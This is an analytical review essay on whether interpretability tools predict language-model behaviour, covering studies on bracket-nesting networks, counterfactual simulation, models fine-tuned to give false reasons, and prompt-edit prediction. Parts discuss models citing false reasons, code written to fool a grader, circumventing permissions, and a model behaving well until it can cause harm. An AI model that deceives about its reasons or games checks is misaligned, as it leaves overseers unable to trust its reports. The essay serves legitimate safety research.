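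A string such as (()()) is properly nested, which means that every closing bracket closes an earlier opening one. The string ))(( has two brackets of each kind but is not nested. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of n symbols. A network could accept strings by either of two rules:

- Equal count: o(n) = c(n).
- Nesting: o(n) = c(n), and o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j.

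Every string in the training data satisfied both rules, equal counts and proper nesting, or neither, so a network could label them all correctly using either rule. Li and colleagues trained 270 small transformers with one to three layers, and each correctly labelled at least 99 per cent of new strings of the same kind. The researchers then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal counts but without proper nesting. A network that counts should accept all of these, and one that checks nesting should reject them all.

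The networks' behaviour varied widely. Sixty-six accepted every string, and 28 rejected at least 90 per cent. Another 18, all with a single layer, classified strings by the first symbol alone and accepted any that started with an opening bracket. These networks can't have used this rule on familiar strings, because it would have wrongly accepted half of the strings they had to reject.

Li and colleagues forecast which rule a network would follow by looking only at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. At the end of a string, each head spreads its attention over the earlier symbols. Some heads gave the positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones either more attention or less attention than all the other positions. They predicted that a network with at least one such head would follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, this prediction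 was right for 96 per cent of the networks they flagged, but it missed 32 per cent of the networks that mostly followed the rule.

The number of layers and the training settings also influence which rule a network learns, so Li and colleagues compared forecasts based on these settings with forecasts based on the network's attention heads. They scored each method by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect method scores 1. When the forecaster could learn from other networks with the same settings, the settings scored 0.95 and the heads 0.85. When the researchers held back every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay (a setting that keeps weights small), the settings scored only 0.54 on those networks, while the heads scored 0.73. The internals were therefore most useful when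 nobody had observed comparable networks, as is the case for a developer with a new kind of model.

A head whose presence predicts that a network will follow the nesting rule need not help the network follow it. Li and colleagues made every head in each network attend equally to all earlier symbols. Networks whose heads had always favoured the offending positions then followed the rule less, as expected. But most of the relevant heads had switched between favouring and avoiding those positions, depending on how the string ended. Networks with these heads followed the rule more closely after the change, so the switching heads had apparently been hindering it.

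Li and colleagues found this result when they classified the heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they instead classified them by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only data a forecaster has, flattening the attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types.

A second task gives clearer evidence that a feature can predict behaviour without causing it. Li and colleagues studied 79 larger networks that turned English statements into questions. For "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front gives the right question. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", where only the main-clause rule gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" Heads that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences were a fairly good sign that a network had learned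 the main-clause rule, with an AUROC of 0.76, but disabling those heads changed almost nothing. They resemble the barometer in the debate over the symmetry thesis, which predicts a storm without explaining it.

Li and colleagues accept that their method may be hard to extend. They knew both candidate rules in advance and could check their forecasts on hundreds of networks, advantages that a company with one large model lacks.

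### Checking whether a model used its usual method

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, worked mainly with one language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to predict whether its answers to unfamiliar prompts were correct. In one of their tasks, the model has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The right answer is Mary, the name that occurs only once. Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

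1. The researchers describe how the model solves familiar prompts in a short causal diagram. Here, the prompt determines whether the name it needs came first or second, and this position determines the answer.
2. They find the part of the activations that stores the position. To do this, they copy part of the activations from one familiar prompt into a run on another, and adjust which part they copy until the answers change as the diagram implies.
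3. They run the model on an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with names from another language, and save the stored position. Suppose the model has answered with the first name.
4. They copy the saved position into runs on several familiar prompts that the model normally gets right. For "When Carl and Dora went to the shop, Carl gave a drink to", the answer should change from Dora to Carl.
5. They check how often the answers change as they should. If they nearly always do, the researchers predict that the answer to the unfamiliar prompt was correct.

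With k familiar prompts, the score for the unfamiliar one is

score = (number of runs that give the answer the diagram implies) / k.

Nine matches in ten runs would give a score of 0.9. A low score suggests that the model did not work out the position in its usual way, so any correct answer may have been luck.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, each with two kinds of change to the prompts, such as spelling mistakes, rewording or a distracting passage. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten cases and raised the average AUROC by 13.84 per cent over earlier baselines. The baselines included the model's confidence, measured by its output token probabilities, and probes that read the activations at the end of the prompt.

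The method that better predicts a model's mistakes on familiar prompts can be the worse one when the prompts change. In one task, the model had to say whether a price lay within a given range. On familiar prompts, a probe predicted its mistakes better than counterfactual simulation did, with an AUROC of 0.955 against 0.907. When the researchers changed the currency sign, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.627, while that of counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856. But counterfactual simulation depended on locating the answer in the output, and a version that compared only the opening tokens scored 0.624.

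The method depends heavily on step 1. For exam questions from many subjects, Huang and colleagues knew little more than that the model had to choose one of several options, and the method had no overall advantage over using the model's confidence. Counterfactual simulation also doesn't predict the answer in advance, since the model has already answered and the method requires k further runs. It is useful when nobody knows the right answer, because rerunning the model would not show whether its answer is correct.

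Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses to reach its answer can reliably indicate what it will do. This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that some heads predicted a rule without helping to apply it, but the two studies made different comparisons. Li and colleagues compared networks, and a by-product of learning a rule can show which networks have learned it. Huang and colleagues compared prompts for a single model, so a by-product present on every prompt couldn't show which ones the model got wrong.

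Nobody has a causal diagram for harder reasoning. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest to predict from a model's internals whether it will still solve an olympiad mathematics problem after someone changes the details. In a first trial with an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe on the last token of the problem was right in about 58 per cent of cases, and a method based on the model's confidence while it reasoned in about 69 per cent. Both figures are quite uncertain, and guessing would be right half the time.

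### Models that give false reasons

If a model explains its decisions honestly, researchers may not need to look inside it. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pando* that many tests of interpretability tools do not control for this possibility, so a tool may get credit for something researchers could have learned by asking the model.

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, Gemma-2-2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the model reads ten facts about a car, such as its brand, colour and price, and says whether to buy it. The rule is a decision tree that uses one to four of these facts. They trained a third of the copies to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third to give no reasons, and a third to cite facts that the rule doesn't use.

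A predictor built from language models was given ten of a copy's decisions and had to predict 90 others. In most conditions it also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. The table shows the percentage of decisions it predicted correctly.

| Help besides the ten examples | Model gives no reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
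| The model's own reasons | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

A gradient measures how much the model's preference for "yes" over "no" would change if its representation of a given fact changed slightly, and relevance patching refines the same idea. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, only a few of which are active at a time. Circuit tracing follows how features contribute to one another and to the output. When the model gave true reasons, no method worked better than reading them, but when it gave false reasons or none, only the two gradient-based methods helped.

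Zhong and colleagues then examined what each tool's scores depended on. Whether a fact belonged to the hidden rule explained about 56 per cent of the variation in relevance-patching scores and 19 per cent in gradient scores, but at most about 2 per cent in the scores of the other tools they analysed. These last tools can detect that the model has represented the car's colour, but it does so because the colour is in the prompt, whether or not the decision depends on it.

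The gains are small in absolute terms. For rules that used four facts, every method in the table was right 57 to 61 per cent of the time. Zhong and colleagues also tried a simple program that did not use the model's internals but assumed that the rule was a decision tree. It sampled trees that fitted the ten examples and took a vote among them. It was right 77.1 per cent of the time when the model gave no reasons and 78.5 per cent when the reasons were false, close to the results for relevance patching. Knowing the form of the rule therefore improved prediction nearly as much as the best method that used the network's internals. An AI agent tested 78 ways of improving the predictor over about 25 hours and added only one or two percentage points.

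Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that artificial rules in a small model may not resemble the causes of real behaviour. They also chose the ten examples at random, whereas a real investigator would choose the next question based on earlier answers. They still find it worrying that most of the tools failed in such a simple case.

### Predicting what a changed prompt will do

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program. They judge an explanation by whether it helps an observer predict how the model will respond to a particular change in its input. Yanda Chen and colleagues proposed this criterion, called counterfactual simulatability, in 2023.

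One of their cases is a script with a function called randomNum(max, min), which adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1. The call randomNum(10, 2) can therefore return anything from 2 to 11. Google's model Gemma-3-27B described the range wrongly in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names apparently caused the mistake, and someone who knew this could have predicted the effect of renaming them.

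Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of investigation with a system called CHIVE. It runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations, and an AI investigator picks out surprising responses. For each one, the investigator edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. These experiments supplied the test questions for another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, which read a transcript and a proposed edit and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it shifted the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the shift was 15 points or less.

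Some versions of the predictor could also consult one of three tools up to five times:

- An activation oracle is a language model that has learned to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the active features, with a short description of each.

None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models that Karvonen and colleagues studied in detail. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

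The predictor did use the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder produced a description of a random number "between min and max", a useful clue. But other outputs were misleading or left out what mattered, which cancelled the gains. The descriptions usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour itself, but the predictor could already see both in the transcript. It needed to know whether that part of the prompt caused the behaviour. For edits that did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included such a connection in only 0.6 per cent of cases.

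The same kinds of tool had succeeded in earlier tests, in which researchers fine-tuned a model to hide something, such as a secret word. An investigator could look for a concept that was active in the network but absent from the conversation. This strategy does not work when an ordinary phrase in the prompt causes the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to train two models, with 8 billion and 397 billion parameters, to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. Both improved greatly, including on a kind of transcript they had not trained on. They also became better at judging whether a planted hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, had influenced their answer to an exam question. But they did not clearly outperform Claude Opus 4.8, which only read the transcripts. In a separate comparison, models predicted themselves no better than another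 model trained on the same data did, which counts against their having special access to their own workings. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because many contained specific, confident claims that were wrong.

### The limits of the negative result

Anyone who can run the model can answer this test's questions without a tool, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Karvonen and colleagues defend the test as a stand-in for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised, without saying so, that it was being tested. They ruled out tools that change activations, because these would come close to running the experiment itself. They do not know how well an ideal predictor could do, since some effects may be impossible to predict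 without running the model.

In a blog post about the study, Karvonen and colleagues discuss its implications for system cards, the reports that companies publish with new models. Anthropic's system cards use tools like these. The study mostly tested simple behaviour, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, whereas system cards examine more sophisticated behaviour, such as writing code to fool a grader. The more sophisticated behaviour may have clearer representations for a tool to find.

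System cards also tend to describe what a model believed, for example that getting around its permissions was legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues note that this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it believed otherwise. Saying that it would have is a claim about cause and effect, of the kind the tools did not help to predict. The researchers recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them, and separating what a reader could learn from the transcript from what only the tools revealed. The separation is sensible because, in all four published cases they looked at where the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour.

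The failure may have occurred because activations do not contain enough information about causes, in which case researchers would also have to study the weights or circuits. Alternatively, activations may contain the information but current tools may not extract it, or the predictor may need better guidance in using the tools. Zhong and colleagues' results are weak evidence against simply turning to circuits, since circuit tracing did not help their predictor. Gradients did help it, and none of the three tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested uses gradients.

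### Why the four results are compatible

These studies addressed different questions, used models of very different sizes and compared their results with different baselines, so it would be a mistake to tally them as two in favour of forecasting from internals, one against and one undecided.

| Study | Models | What the researchers forecast | What internals had to beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 270 networks with up to about 150,000 parameters | Which rule a network applies to new strings | Depth and training settings |
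| Huang and colleagues | Mainly one model with 8 billion | Whether an answer is correct | The model's confidence and ordinary probes |
| Zhong and colleagues | 720 copies of a model with 2 billion | Decisions in 90 new cases | Ten examples, with or without the model's reasons |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Two models with 8 and 27 billion | Whether an edit changes a behaviour | A strong language model that reads the transcript |

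The choice of baseline alone can decide the result. Forecasts from the attention heads scored 0.73 on unfamiliar settings, compared with 0.54 for forecasts from the training settings, but on familiar settings they scored 0.85 compared with 0.95. Claude Opus 4.8 is a particularly demanding baseline because it has extensive information about how language models behave and is given the text that usually contains the cause. A tool could reveal something true about the model and still add nothing to Claude's predictions.

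The researchers also differed in how much they knew before they examined the models' internals. Li and colleagues knew that a network would probably either count brackets or check their nesting, so they knew which attention patterns to look for. Huang and colleagues had most success where earlier research had worked out how the model solved the task. Karvonen and colleagues tested tools that had to describe a model's internals without a prior hypothesis about what mattered. The results fit the view that internals help most when researchers use them to check for a specific mechanism they already have in mind.

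In both of the more sceptical studies, the tools that failed described mainly what the model had represented, but predicting its decision required knowing what that decision depended on. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by copying activations from one run to another and observing the effect.

### What interpretability should promise

In the essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue against trying to understand language models by working up from small parts. They compare the models to the weather and to living things. Meteorologists do not follow individual molecules, and psychologists do not explain a decision by listing every neuron's contribution. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend starting from patterns across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and learning to measure and adjust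 these patterns directly.

Its main argument is that any explanation short enough for people to work with must leave out some of what an advanced model does. The model's weights fill terabytes, and if a paragraph could capture everything it does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. The omissions will tend to be the unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

This is a good argument against expecting a short and complete explanation of a large model. It is a weaker argument against forecasting one particular behaviour, which may depend on a small part of what the model has learned. One kind of attention head was enough to predict how most of the bracket networks would treat a class of new strings, although nobody had a full account of any of the networks. The recommended alternative must be tested in the same way. A pattern that corresponds to honesty is a reading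 of the activations, and Karvonen and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that such a reading alone will reveal what a decision depends on. Intervening on the pattern would provide better evidence.

The essay also cites the field's record of methods that seemed promising and then failed, including maps of the image regions that supposedly drove a classifier's decision. For one such technique, the maps hardly changed when researchers replaced trained weights with random ones. The most recent example is from March 2025, when researchers at Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests. The essay calls the returns from interpretability "roughly nonexistent". Huang and colleagues' results are an exception, though only for tasks whose mechanism researchers already partly knew.

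Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, and his colleagues drew a more moderate conclusion later that year. They argued that the field should give up complete reverse engineering as its main goal and concentrate on practical problems, trying simple methods first and using tasks that can show whether a method helps. The experiments with baselines support this approach. Without the transcript-only predictor, Karvonen and colleagues might have credited their tools with predictions that could be made from the transcript alone.

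Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could become a way of evaluating models alongside benchmarks, if its claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Their example is a model that translates "the doctor" into Spanish with the masculine "el". Suppose researchers find a neuron that causes this choice, and every doctor in the training data was a man. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would make the translation biased, or to men. Both accounts fit all the training data, but they lead to different predictions about a sentence in which the doctor is a woman.

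Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Attention patterns do worst, failing all three. That rating seems too harsh on prediction, since Li and colleagues succeeded in predicting with attention patterns, though in small networks with two known rules.

Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, complain that most mechanistic work "remains fundamentally descriptive" and usually covers a single finished model. They want researchers to predict a model's properties from how its developers train it, as companies already do for its average error on text. The bracket networks give this proposal some support, since training settings predicted the rule better than attention did whenever similar networks were available. But much of that advantage disappears when a developer changes the settings, and the developer would then have a reason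 to examine the network's internals.

### From checkable forecasts to rare ones

All these proposals rely on forecasts that somebody can check, but the most important questions about AI safety concern acts that may happen only once, in circumstances nobody can reproduce. Suppose a model behaves well until it has a real chance to cause harm. A forecaster who knew a great deal about ordinary text could predict the model almost perfectly until that moment. A long record of success would therefore be no evidence that the forecaster understood the model, and the next forecast could still be wrong.

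Researchers could respond by asking for harder forecasts, such as the exact probability of every token, or what the model will write after some of its attention heads are switched off. General knowledge of text is little help with the second task, so success would probably require some understanding of how the network works. Even then, success would not prove that the forecaster has identified the right mechanism. Different mechanisms can produce the same output on every case researchers check and differ on the one they care about. The bracket networks, for example, gave the same answers until they were tested on strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but no proper nesting. A compact proof would rule this out for the inputs it covers, but none of the four studies offers such a guarantee.

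Even a method that carries over perfectly can produce mostly false alarms when the behaviour it predicts is rare. Huang and colleagues tested their predictions on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 leads a model to do something seriously harmful, and that a method flags 90 per cent of these prompts and 5 per cent of the harmless ones. Among a million prompts, it will flag 90 harmful ones and 49,995 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 556 will be correct. It will also miss ten harmful prompts. The method might still help decide which cases to examine first, but nobody could rely on it to show that a model is safe.

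Karvonen and colleagues think that failure on checkable questions is a bad sign for questions that nobody can check, while success would give only some additional confidence. This is reasonable but not certain, because, as they acknowledge, sophisticated behaviour may be easier to read from activations than a coding mistake. Testing this requires models with rare behaviour that researchers can eventually confirm. Planting the behaviour by fine-tuning is the easiest way to get such models, but it may leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to find. Another way is to let the behaviour arise in training, as it did in the bracket networks. Their training data left the choice of rule open, only some of them learned to check nesting, and the researchers could compare their forecasts with what each network went on to do.
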